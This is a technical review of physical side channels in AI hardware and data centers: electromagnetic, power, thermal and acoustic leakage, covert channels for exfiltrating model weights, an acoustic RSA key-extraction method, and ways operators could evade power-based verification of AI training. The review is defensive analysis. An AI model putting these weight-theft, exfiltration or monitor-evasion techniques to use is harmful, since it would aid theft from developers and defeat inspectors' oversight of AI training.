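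Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, reviewed the field in *Spilling the Neural Tea*, an April 2026 article on the blog *Computer Architecture Today*. He reaches a similar conclusion about scale, that no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of large language models. But he argues that an attacker may not need the exact weights, because a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs that matter would be enough. Partial information, such as the sign of each weight, the share of weights that are zero, or the way the developer rounded them, could help to train such a copy.

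This argument is reasonable, but so far it describes research still to be done. Rakin notes that such methods usually assume the attacker has some of the training data, and nobody has shown how much this partial information would reduce the cost of copying a large model.

### What changes in a data center

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled the machines. A data center would lack several of the conditions that made the experiments work.

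The most important condition is that the attacker knows the inputs. A customer of an AI service can choose a prompt, but the provider may add hidden instructions to it, process it together with other customers' requests and send it to any of thousands of machines. In Kraken's far-field leakage tests, by contrast, every batch contained 32 or 128 copies of one input.

Secret models pose a further problem. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using a table that is part of the model. Llama's table is public, so Horvath and colleagues could calculate exactly which numbers entered the first layer. An attacker would not have a secret model's table, so would not know those numbers even after choosing every prompt. The fixed table also rules out the trick of setting inputs to zero, because no token produces a list with zeros in the right places. Without that trick, Horvath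 and colleagues estimate up to $2^{44}$ combinations for each weight, even if the attacker can hold the other inputs in the sum constant. They think holding those inputs constant might require firing a laser at the chip.

A model in training is even harder to attack this way, because each training step changes the weights and the attacker can't record the same weights for long enough to average the traces. An attacker would do better to wait until the developer deploys the finished model, because its weights then stay fixed for weeks or months.

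A GPU's clock speed and the order of its work vary from run to run, which makes its traces hard to line up but doesn't prevent the attack. In BarraCUDA, software that stretches each trace to fit the others weakened the leakage, so the researchers used it only to find the right moment, then lined up the original traces there. On the RTX 4090, the clock rose from 2,565 to 2,865 MHz when Horvath and colleagues increased the batch from 32 to 128, but the weights still leaked at the lower frequency.

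Packaging is a strong obstacle to near-field attacks. The Jetson boards are small and cool enough for an attacker to expose the chip and keep it running with a fan. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink from an RTX 4090 could damage it or make it shut down, and the liquid-cooled GPUs in current AI racks produce much more heat. BarraCUDA suggests a way around this, because its probe worked next to capacitors on the circuit board. A sensor hidden among a server's power components might collect useful signals with the cooling in place, but someone would have to install it.

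One sensor would cover only part of the computation, because GPUs divide their work among processing blocks. The Jetson Nano has one block and the Orin Nano has eight, while a data-center GPU has more than a hundred. According to BarraCUDA, an attacker might need several probes to cover a large chip. The largest models are also spread over many GPUs, with each GPU commonly holding either a slice of every layer or a few complete layers. A thief who wants all the weights has to collect emissions from every GPU that holds a part. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals of a few GPUs, but have not tried it.

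### Do thousands of machines hide one another?

In a memorandum for Congress, Jaikaran and Benson treat the crowding of machines in cloud data centers as protection. A simple calculation supports this for attacks that recover model weights. If an antenna outside the hall receives signals of equal strength from *N* GPUs doing unrelated work, and their activity is the main source of noise, then the noise has *N* times the power and the attacker needs *N* times as many traces to compensate.

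With 40,000 GPUs, the 2 million traces used in Kraken would become 80 billion. Recording them at BarraCUDA's rate of 17 per second would take about 146 years. Even at 1,000 per second it would take two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model. The extra distance and the walls would add to these times.

Averaging reduces interference from unrelated signals, so crowding makes the attack harder but not impossible. An attacker can also limit how many machines the sensor picks up. A directional antenna might isolate one row of racks, and a sensor inside a server would pick up little from other servers. Maia and colleagues found that GPUs in the same computer did not disturb their measurements as long as the power cables were more than 7 mm apart.

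Neighbouring GPUs that work in sync with the target hide its weights better than unrelated GPUs do, but they hide the model's structure less well. GPUs that share a model process the same input at the same time, each with its own slice of the weights. When the attacker repeats a prompt, the other GPUs repeat their signals along with the target, so averaging the repetitions does not remove those signals. The attacker has to use many more different prompts instead.

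Many GPUs working in step leak a model's structure more strongly than one does. If 72 GPUs start and finish each layer together, their radiated power adds up to 72 times that of one GPU. In open space that would extend the range about 8.5 times, from Xiao and colleagues' six metres to roughly 50. This estimate favours the attacker because it leaves out the effect of the metal racks and assumes that every GPU radiates as strongly as a gaming card in a desktop computer.

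Nobody appears to have tested these attacks in a real data hall. The published experiments on interference mostly ran the competing work on the target GPU itself. Maia and colleagues, for instance, found that their accuracy fell below 50% when background tasks took up 45% to 50% of the card's capacity. The signal from a neighbouring machine would have to be about as strong at the sensor to have the same effect.

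### Defences on the chip

Chip and software designers can also make the signal less useful at its source. BarraCUDA's researchers recommend shuffling and masking, both borrowed from cryptography.

Shuffling performs a layer's multiplications in a new random order each time, so the attacker no longer knows which moment in a trace belongs to which weight. If a multiplication can fall at any of *n* moments, the correlation at each one drops to about $1/n$, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about $n^2$. With 16 possible moments, 300,000 traces would become about 77 million. An attacker who adds up the signal from all 16 moments can limit the increase to a factor of roughly 16, or 4.8 million traces.

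Masking here means that the chip splits each secret number into random parts and works on them separately, not that it drowns the signal in noise. It might store a weight of 5 as 12 and −7 for one calculation, and as −3 and 8 for the next. Neither part alone reveals anything about the weight, so the correlation with any single register disappears. An attacker can still combine the leakage of both parts, but this takes many more traces. Kraken took its idea of combining several moments from attacks of this kind.

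Masking slows computation because it requires at least two multiplications in place of one and a constant supply of random numbers. In a data center limited by its power supply, that could halve the output of the protected machines.

BarraCUDA also proposes a change with much less overhead for some networks. Many layers add a constant, called a bias, to the finished sum. If the chip started from the bias instead of zero, the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together. For 16-bit numbers, that would raise the number of combinations from about 65,000 to 4.3 billion. The change would do little for language models such as Llama, whose layers mostly have no biases.

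Other measures protect a network's structure. Maia and colleagues added operations whose results the network never used, which misled their own reconstruction of the layers. Xiao and colleagues suggest running a dummy network on the same GPU, and Liang and colleagues suggest inserting many short layers that do not change the result. All these measures take computing time, and none stops an attacker from noticing that the GPU is busy.

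Horvath and colleagues conclude in Kraken that metal shielding would stop the far-field leakage with no need for masking or shuffling. Shielding helps less against someone who can put a probe on the board. When the BarraCUDA researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, the company acknowledged them and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

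## What do power draw, heat and cooling reveal about AI training?

A shielded hall must still draw power and shed heat, and both rise and fall with the work inside. An outside observer can use them to estimate how much computing a site can do and to see whether it is busy. With a fast enough meter, the observer can probably also tell whether the site is training a model, but these measurements do not reveal the model's weights.

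### Why training makes the load pulse

Training a large model takes many thousands of repeated steps. In each step, every GPU processes its own share of the data, then all the GPUs exchange results and update the model together. None can continue until the slowest has finished. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that GPUs run near their maximum power while computing and can fall close to idle while communicating. Depending on the job, these drops occur as often as about once a second or as rarely as once every tens of seconds. In the paper's recording of a large job on H100 racks, most of the power variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The paper estimates that the swings reach tens or hundreds of megawatts in the largest jobs.

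A simple calculation gives a power swing of similar size. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power and about 100 watts when idle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates that, with power-supply losses included, this 600-watt drop becomes 667 watts at the grid, or 66.7 megawatts if 100,000 GPUs all go idle together. Real jobs usually swing less because they do some of their communication while still computing.

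The pulse in power draw comes mostly from GPUs waiting for one another. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a single A100 during training. Its draw of about 370 watts rose and fell by only a few watts at each training step. When 10,000 GPUs are synchronized, their combined draw swings 10,000 times as much as that of one GPU. If they are doing unrelated work, it varies only about 100 times as much, the square root of their number.

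Slower events also show up in the power draw. The job pauses now and then to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that a fault does not destroy weeks of work. After a serious fault, all the GPUs stop, then restart from the last checkpoint. Even a minor problem that slows one machine can lower the power draw of the whole job, because the other machines have to wait for it. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, about a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs.

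### Inside the building

The power cable of a single GPU reveals the most detail. Maia and colleagues used magnetic readings from one such cable to work out a neural network's layers. Several studies in 2026 addressed the simpler problem of telling whether a GPU is training a model, running a finished one (inference), or doing something else.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of an H200, a data-center GPU. They took 930 five-second recordings at 10 million samples per second, covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier chose the right category 97% of the time for models absent from its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, when the GPU is mostly moving data to and from memory and draws less power. Most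 of the useful signal lay below 20 kHz, and accuracy barely changed when they kept only one sample in 256.

Readings taken much less often can also reveal training if they cover more kinds of measurement. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine measurements that NVIDIA GPUs report about themselves, including power, temperature and memory use, at one reading per second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, they distinguished training runs from all others with 98.2% accuracy. A classifier trained on one type of data-center GPU scored above 90% on the others. However, an eavesdropper would need access to the machine's software to get these readings, and with that access could often look up which jobs were running.

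Building equipment may be an easier target. At Meta's site, main switchboards of about 3 megawatts each feed smaller panels, which each supply a few racks. Meta's monitoring system collects readings from the most critical equipment every three seconds. These readings are too infrequent to follow a one-second pulse, but they can show when a job starts, stops or restarts, and in which halls. An intruder in Meta's power controls might learn more, because the software that limits power also receives the size of each job from the scheduler.

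In a colocation center, where several companies keep servers in one building, a neighbour can collect some of this information without breaking into anything. The current that one tenant draws affects the voltage on the shared wiring, and *Ohm's Law in Data Centers* (Islam and Ren, 2018) used this to track other tenants' power use. Hot air that drifts between servers carries similar information, as *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) showed. Both papers studied sabotage, in which an attacker waits until the neighbours are busy and then draws enough extra power to overload the shared supply. A spy could use the same readings to learn when a neighbour was working hard. This kind of spying matters more to a company renting a few rows of racks than to a developer whose training run fills the building.

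### On the supply line and the grid

A meter on the building's main feed measures everything inside at once. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how well such a meter could find a training run. Searching for one fixed frequency works poorly, because the length of a step drifts as parts overheat or network links become congested. They borrowed a method from sonar that follows a moving tone. It cuts a five-minute recording into $N$ overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz in every frame. It then finds the path through the frames with the best score:

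$$V = \frac{1}{N}\max_{k_1,\dots,k_N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_{k_j,j} - \lambda\sum_{j=2}^{N}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right].$$

Here $k_j$ is the frequency chosen in frame $j$, counted in steps of 1/16 Hz, and $L$ measures on a logarithmic scale how far that frequency stands out from the others in the frame. The penalty $\lambda$ lowers the score when the frequency jumps between frames, so a slowly drifting pulse scores higher than random peaks.

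In simulations, the method found at least 96% of training runs and raised false alarms in 1% of recordings that contained no training run. The fixed-frequency search found 98% of the runs with a steady pulse but only 23% of those whose pulse drifted by about 0.4 Hz. The meter needs to take at least two readings per second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection fell to 33%.

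These figures are predictions. Operators keep their power recordings private, so Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate both the training and inference loads that the method must distinguish. Other work with a regular cycle, such as testing a finished model on a large set of questions, could also look like training.

Clamping a sensor onto the feed requires access to a cable or a substation, but a spy might not need that access. NVIDIA warns that sudden load changes can cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid, and Choukse and colleagues add that lights may flicker. A recorder plugged into a nearby socket could perhaps detect the power swings of a large training run. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and a site with its own high-voltage connection would disturb its neighbours' supply less.

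Very large runs might be detectable much further away. Long transmission lines have natural frequencies below 1 Hz, at which power can oscillate between whole regions. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida drove such an oscillation with a swing of about 200 megawatts, which ended only when operators took the plant out of service. Choukse and colleagues expect that the power draw of large training jobs could swing by much more. The swings may also vary in shape. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes brief dips, bursts separated by idle gaps, and a plain square wave. A grid operator who recorded the shape might get a hint of how the software schedules its work.

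Utilities also compare planned and actual consumption every 5 to 15 minutes. These readings are far too infrequent to show individual training steps, but they would show when a run lasting weeks began and ended, unless the operator immediately gave the GPUs other work. Anyone who obtained the records and knew the site's capacity could roughly estimate how much computing went into a model. They would learn less about the model's design, because the length of a training step depends on the model's size, the amount of data per step, the network and the type of GPU, so many designs could produce the same pulse in power draw.

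### From orbit

Satellite images reveal a site's capacity, often before it is running. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, follows land clearing and construction in free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. It uses much sharper images to identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and their fans. A model then converts the count into the power available for computing. A large site needs too much cooling equipment to hide it easily.

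According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, combining images with permits and hardware specifications allows capacity to be estimated "within surprisingly narrow margins". Outsiders can only partly check this claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimates capacity from satellite images, but sells its model instead of publishing it.

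Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty. For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates 237 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s, as of September 2026. By the third quarter of 2028, it projects 395 megawatts, equivalent to 904,000 H100s. Power would grow by a factor of 1.7 and computing by 4.5, so an analyst who knew the power but guessed the wrong generation of chips could be wrong about computing by a factor of two or more. Pictures give little evidence of who is using the chips, and Epoch AI labels its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the Omaha site as speculative.

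Cooling equipment also sets only an upper limit on activity, since operators install spare units and fill halls gradually. Still, Epoch AI judged from a September 2025 image that two buildings at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, were probably fully operational. A study of NASA data from 2004 to 2024 found that the land surface at data centers warmed by about 2°C on average when the sites opened, though the blogger Andy Masley disputes this. Even if the measurement is right, new roofs and paving can warm the surface whether or not the servers are running. A sharp thermal image of the coolers would be better evidence, but only for the moment when the satellite passed.

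Analysts can study foreign sites in the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on what Huawei's Horinger site reveals about China's shortage of computing power. Rival governments have better satellites than these analysts, so a developer should assume they already know roughly how large its sites are.

### Why slow signals cannot carry the weights

Each power reading combines the power used by an enormous number of operations. An A100, a GPU from 2020, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers. At that rate, each reading from a meter that records twice per second would cover 156 trillion operations on that one GPU. Vast numbers of different models would produce the same readings.

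A meter can also collect only a limited amount of data. The table assumes 16 bits per reading and, very generously, that every bit gives new information about the weights of a 5-terabyte model.

| Source of readings | Readings | Most it could collect | Minimum time for 5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility records | one every 15 minutes | 0.02 bits per second | 71 million years |
| Building telemetry | one every 3 seconds | 5 bits per second | 240,000 years |
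| Fast meter on the main feed | 2 per second | 32 bits per second | 40,000 years |
| Current probe on one GPU | 10 million per second | 160 million bits per second | 3 days |

The probe collects enough data in principle, but it can't pick out single multiplications because capacitors between the cable and the chip smooth out such brief changes in power. Gargiulo and Kulp found little signal above 1 MHz, whereas the BarraCUDA attack on weights needed at least 5 billion samples per second from a probe beside the chip.

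A covert channel could still get small secrets out. Software that raised and lowered the load to send one bit per second would transmit a 256-bit key in just over four minutes.

### Smoothing the load

Operators already pay to flatten these swings, but mainly to protect electrical equipment. Pulses at the wrong frequency can damage turbine shafts, and utilities may limit how far and how fast a customer's load changes. Siemens Energy's *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025) warns of premature damage to nearby generators, and *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) describes the worst case as a blackout affecting millions of Americans. According to *EasyRider* (2026), some planned data centers have failed to win approval because of these swings.

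The quickest remedy is dummy load, pointless arithmetic that keeps GPUs busy while they wait. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed the real job by less than 5% but took up many processor cores because it had to check GPU activity every millisecond. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* presents a faster activity signal. Meta's software runs all the time and backs off when it detects that the real job needs the circuits. It can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU and reduces performance by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from a site-wide job.

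NVIDIA built a similar function into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power may rise or fall, and how long power must be held up after work stops. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of full power, energy use rose by 10.5%. For a job that would otherwise average 100 megawatts, that is about 92 extra gigawatt-hours a year, or $5.5 million at an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour. The function also wears out with use, so each GPU contains a counter to track its remaining life.

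Batteries or capacitors avoid most of this waste by charging while the GPUs wait and discharging while they compute. *EasyRider* describes a rack-level supply that turns an 80% drop in a rack's power into a gradual change at the grid over tens of seconds. The added hardware costs money and takes up rack space. Power-line filters on a shielded hall do not remove the pulse, because they have to let the mains current through and the pulse is a slow change in the size of that current.

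A load can be smooth enough for a utility and still reveal a training run. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that lets a 100-megawatt job vary by 10 megawatts, and a 10-megawatt pulse is easy to measure. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, raising the power during the waiting phases hid none of the runs from their method. They expect a battery large enough to flatten the load entirely would hide the pulse from a meter outside. Meta's result is encouraging, but the company routinely reads power only every one to three seconds, so it might have missed a small ripple at about 1 Hz.

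Smoothing also does little to hide when a run starts and ends. Once the delay expires, the GPUs power down and the drop appears in the utility's records. An operator could hide the end of a run by keeping the GPUs busy with useless work, which is very expensive, or by switching them immediately to useful work with a similar power draw. Switching costs little for a company with more customers than it can serve, and many developers probably do it already.

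### Inspectors want the same signal

Governments that agreed to limit AI training would need a way to check compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists sensors for power use and similar signals as one of six ways to do this. Others include whistleblower programmes and functions built into AI chips. Inspectors would own the sensors, so they would not have to trust the operator's hardware. They could also learn what kind of work was running without seeing the model or its data, which makes the sensors easier for developers to accept.

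An operator might try to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of doing this, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was hiding small LoRA updates among ordinary inference, which their classifier caught 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Detection rose to at least 98% when they added a check for the brief dip in power at each update.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and built a detector using only examples of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It caught all 188 bursts of training hidden in a day of inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the detector is vulnerable to contaminated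 calibration data. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 windows of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the detector missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a problem.

An operator can also disguise training at the level of the whole site. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, an operator who varied the amount of work in each training step avoided detection in up to 73% of five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detection method still caught 87% of these runs. In a small training experiment, varying the work in this way required 93% more computing to reach the same result.

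Power is a poor guide to the amount of computing, because the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated how much undeclared work a power recording could fail to rule out. On A100s, the upper limit was 116% of the machine's declared capacity. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule they constructed to match the expected energy hid 41%. With the strictest extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the upper limit fell to 5.9%. An operator could also split a large run among many small data centers that attract less attention, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

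Smoothing the power draw to protect the grid would make inspection harder, because it weakens the pulse at the main feed. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the batteries and the GPUs, or on the batteries themselves, which have to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Inspectors could then measure the pulse inside the site while observers outside saw a nearly flat load. The inspectors' recordings would be worth stealing, because they would show exactly when the developer was training.

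## What do sound and vibration from GPU servers disclose?

The changes in current measurable on a power line also make parts of a server vibrate, and fans, pumps and transformers add more sound. A microphone 10 cm from a GPU can help an attacker tell which of several known neural networks is running, and one a few metres away can show how heavily a group of servers is loaded. Sound changes far too slowly to reveal a model's weights, but researchers have used sound to recover an encryption key.

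### How fast each source can change

Current flowing through a coil pulls on its windings, and a changing voltage makes some capacitors swell and shrink. In a server's voltage regulators, these vibrations follow the processor's power draw almost instantly, so the air and the microphone limit which frequencies can be recorded. *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis* (Genkin, Shamir and Tromer, 2013) puts the upper limit at about 20 kHz for ordinary microphones and a few hundred kilohertz for ultrasonic ones. Air absorbs higher frequencies within a very short distance.

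Recording sound up to 300 kHz takes 600,000 samples per second, about 8,000 times fewer than the BarraCUDA attack on weights needed. The words a language model produces are also mostly unrecoverable from sound. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* traced the radio signal that identified them to a band from 0 to 150 MHz, and sound could cover at most the lowest 0.2% of that. Coil whine is in principle fast enough to reveal a model's structure, because Xiao and colleagues could still identify layers from radio recordings reduced to 10,000 samples per second.

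Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, which is 100 or 120 Hz depending on the country. Part of the hum comes from the iron core and stays nearly constant. The rest comes from the windings and grows with the load. It responds quickly enough to follow the one-second pulse of a training run.

Fans respond to temperature, which lags behind power. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) measured a delay of about 60 seconds when the test servers went from 230 to 845 watts. Pumps probably respond even more slowly, because the water stores heat.

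| Source | What it follows | How fast it can change | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coils and capacitors | The processor's power draw | Up to a few hundred thousand times a second | The kind of operation, or which known network is running |
| Transformers | The load on the hall | Tens of times a second | Training pulses, starts and stops |
| Fans | Server temperature | Within about a minute | Average load |
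| Pumps | Coolant temperature | A minute or more | Average load |

### An encryption key in an hour

Genkin, Shamir and Tromer took about an hour to recover 4,096-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption method, from the sound of laptops running the free encryption program GnuPG. For some laptop models, an ordinary mobile phone 30 cm away was enough to record it. A sensitive laboratory microphone worked from 1 metre, or from 4 metres when placed in a $40 plastic dish.

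The sound came from the circuits that supply power to the processor. On one old desktop computer, the researchers cooled a bank of capacitors one at a time with freezing spray, and the sound changed dramatically for only one of them, which was visibly deteriorating. Older machines generally leaked more useful sound, so data centers that replace their hardware every few years may be somewhat less exposed.

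A laptop performs billions of operations per second, so no microphone can follow them individually. The attack gets around this by having the laptop decrypt chosen messages. An RSA key depends on two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, whose product is public, so anyone who learns *q* can calculate *p*. The attack finds *q* one binary digit at a time, starting with the most significant.

Suppose *q* has four binary digits and the attacker knows only that the first is 1. To test the second, the attacker sends 1011 (11 in decimal), which has the known 1 first, a 0 for the digit being tested, and 1s for the rest.

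- If the second digit of *q* is 1, then *q* is at least 12. The number 11 is smaller, so the software works with it unchanged.
- If the second digit is 0, then *q* is at most 11. The software subtracts *q* and continues with the remainder, which is 3 or less.

With a real key, the first case leaves a long run of 1s and the second leaves a shorter number that looks random. GnuPG then multiplies by that number 2,048 times. The run of 1s produces blocks of zeros inside the calculation, which cause the software to skip some steps. The difference in power draw therefore lasts for hundreds of milliseconds, long enough to hear. The attacker needs to recover only the top 1,024 digits, at about 3.5 seconds each, and can calculate the rest with known mathematics.

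A popular email plug-in decrypted incoming mail automatically, so an attacker could get the laptop to decrypt these messages by emailing them disguised as spam.

GnuPG's developers released a fix when the paper came out. Software can also multiply each message by a random number before decrypting it, so that the attacker no longer controls the input. Running extra work on a second processor core to add noise was less successful. When Genkin and colleagues tried it, the useful signal moved to lower frequencies, which are easier to record.

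The acoustic attack on GnuPG does not carry over to model weights. In GnuPG, a single digit of the key affected the operations throughout a decryption. A neural network weight usually has no effect on which operations come next, and it affects the signal for only a few clock cycles. Encryption keys in a data center are a more realistic target, but only if the software that uses them accepts messages from outsiders, lacks the fix and runs within a few metres of a microphone.

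### Telling neural networks apart

Little published work deals with the sound of GPUs, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used sound to learn anything about a language model. In the main experiment, reported in *Music to My Ears*, Arefin and Serwadda (2024) put a microphone rated to 80 kHz beside a desktop computer and recorded its RTX 2060 Super gaming card while it ran ten well-known image-recognition networks. They removed the computer's side panel, and they fixed the card's fan at 60% of full speed to keep its noise constant.

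At 10 cm, the classifier identified the correct network up to 85.5% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy depended on the images and fell to 59.5% with a single grey picture. At 120 cm, the 85.5% dropped to 49%.

The classifier identified the right family at most 42% of the time when the card ran modified versions of the networks and the classifier had been trained only on recordings of the originals. The method matches networks to earlier recordings and does not work out the layers of an unfamiliar one. An attacker would have no such recordings of a secret frontier model. The radio attacks by Xiao and colleagues recovered far more, from five metres away.

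### Listening to a neighbour's fans

Fan noise carries less detail than coil whine but is much louder. In a colocation center, a malicious tenant could use fan noise, just as it could use voltage or heat, to time an overload of the shared power supply. Islam and Yang's team assumed that the tenant would mount microphones on its own rack.

In a quiet laboratory, the energy of the fan noise rose with roughly the 6.8th power of the servers' power draw, so 10% more power nearly doubled it. The researchers also ran 20 servers in a working data center, their university's machine room, where the air conditioner drowned out the fans. Most of the air conditioner's noise was at low frequencies, so they discarded everything below 200 Hz. Raising the servers' power from 2.8 to 4 kilowatts then increased the noise energy by a factor of 1.7, whereas the laboratory formula predicts a factor of about 11.

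The attacker also has to separate the noise of several neighbours. The researchers' software did this without a map of the room, by looking for groups of racks whose noise rose and fell together. It detected 54% of the moments when an overload was possible, and 48% of its alarms were correct. Each microphone covered only a few metres. Islam and colleagues found that sound was quicker than heat, which took around 100 seconds to travel from the neighbours' servers to the attacker's sensor.

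For a developer with its own building, the equivalent sound comes from the cooling fans outside. A listener beyond the fence could learn roughly the same things from that sound as from a power meter, but with a longer delay.

### What changes in a large hall

Air-cooled halls are often louder than 85 dB, the level at which employers commonly offer hearing protection. Most of that noise is at a few kilohertz or below, so it masks the ultrasonic part of coil whine less than the audible part. However, air absorbs roughly 1 dB per metre at 40 kHz and several dB per metre at 100 kHz, in addition to the normal loss with distance.

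Having many identical machines in a hall makes it harder for a distant microphone to pick out one of them, but hardly affects a close microphone. If a microphone is 10 cm from its target and 1 metre from an equally loud neighbour, the target's sound arrives 20 dB stronger. An attacker who can hide a microphone inside a server could therefore ignore the noise from most of the hall.

Sound also travels slowly enough that, in a hall 30 metres long, noise from the furthest rack arrives almost 90 milliseconds after noise from the nearest. Echoes between hard surfaces can last a second or more. A language model often produces a token before such echoes fade, and passes through each layer much faster. Even with no background noise, the sounds of the layers would overlap at a microphone across the hall, though it could still pick up slow training pulses and the start and end of a run.

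Liquid cooling removes most of the server fans, whose noise is itself a signal but also hides coil whine. It also connects every rack by pipe to pumps and coolers elsewhere in the building. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study of how inspectors could stop a data center's owner from smuggling data past them, reports that water-filled pipes can carry sound very well. The study found few strong case studies of sound travelling along such pipes, and an eavesdropper would have to separate a processor's faint vibration from the much stronger vibration of the pumps.

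### Optical fibre as a vibration sensor

Optical fibre can act as a microphone through distributed acoustic sensing, a technique that began as a way to monitor earthquakes, pipelines and traffic. An instrument at one end sends pulses of light down the fibre, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back (*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing*, 2026). Vibration stretches the fibre slightly, which changes the returning light. The time the light takes to return shows where along the fibre the vibration occurred.

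Each pulse has to come back before the next one leaves, and following a vibration takes at least two pulses per cycle. The highest frequency that a simple instrument can record is therefore

$$f_{\max} = \frac{v}{4L},$$

where $L$ is the length of the fibre and $v$ is the speed of light in glass, about 200,000 km per second. The limit is 1,250 Hz for 40 km of fibre and 50 kHz for 1 km. In practice the figures can be lower. *Machine Learning For Distributed Acoustic Sensors* (2019) describes a system that covers 40 km in steps of 10 metres, up to 500 Hz.

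An attacker may not need an unused fibre. In *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks*, Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026) describe a steady light signal that can share a fibre with ordinary data. They also stress that the readings depend on how firmly the fibre is held in its cable and the cable in its surroundings. A fibre lying loose in a duct picks up much less than one clamped to a vibrating frame.

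Ordinary optical fibre responds poorly to sound in the air. In *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made it more sensitive by winding 5 to 15 metres of it around a cylinder, which an attacker would have to place in the room. They tested it with sounds of 60 to 90 dB at distances of 10 cm to 2 metres. An online summary, *How Ordinary Fiber Optic Cables Can Be Repurposed as Hidden Microphones*, reports that transcription software got fewer than 20% of the words wrong. SOFX's *Fiber Optic Lines Can Record Nearby Speech and Evade Bug Detectors* (2026) reports that a second team, at the University of Edinburgh, also recovered speech from fibre. Standard bug detectors do not detect either method.

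Both teams were trying to pick up speech, but their results suggest that a coil of fibre beside a rack would also register its fans, which are louder than conversation and have their main tones in the same frequency range. A five-blade fan turning 6,000 times a minute produces a tone at 500 Hz. An eavesdropper could learn the average load from the fan noise. Picking up coil whine would require a short fibre in close contact with the server.

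### Sound as a covert channel

Hidden transmitters can send far more data by sound than a server leaks accidentally. MIRI cites experiments in which purpose-built ultrasonic devices sent 180,000 bits per second through 6 metres of air and 17 million through 63.5 mm of steel. At those rates, sending a 5-terabyte model would take seven years through the air and 27 days through the steel.

The steel result is a concern for shielded enclosures because the signal can cross a wall that has no holes. But the attacker would need to press a device against each side of the wall, with gel on clean, flat metal, and feed the weights to the inside device.

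### Protecting conversations and machines

Staff conversations may be the most valuable sound in the building to an eavesdropper. An hour of conversation contains about 9,000 words, and engineers discussing why a training run failed could reveal methods that no recording of a GPU would. Hiding a microphone in a meeting room also takes much less skill than any attack on a server.

ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, grades walls by sound transmission class (STC), which is roughly how many decibels quieter speech becomes when it passes through the wall. The usual requirement is Sound Group 3, an STC of at least 45, at which someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. Rooms with amplified sound, such as those for video calls, need Sound Group 4, an STC of at least 50. Where the construction does not meet the requirement, loudspeakers or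 vibrating devices on walls, doors and ducts can add masking noise.

These grades suit meeting rooms better than GPU halls. STC covers only 125 to 4,000 Hz, which leaves out transformer hum and ultrasonic coil whine, and the rules are meant to prevent accidental overhearing rather than a deliberate technical attack. Genkin and colleagues found no public US government standard for the sound of modern electronics. They identified three acoustic documents from October 1970, which the government had since cancelled.

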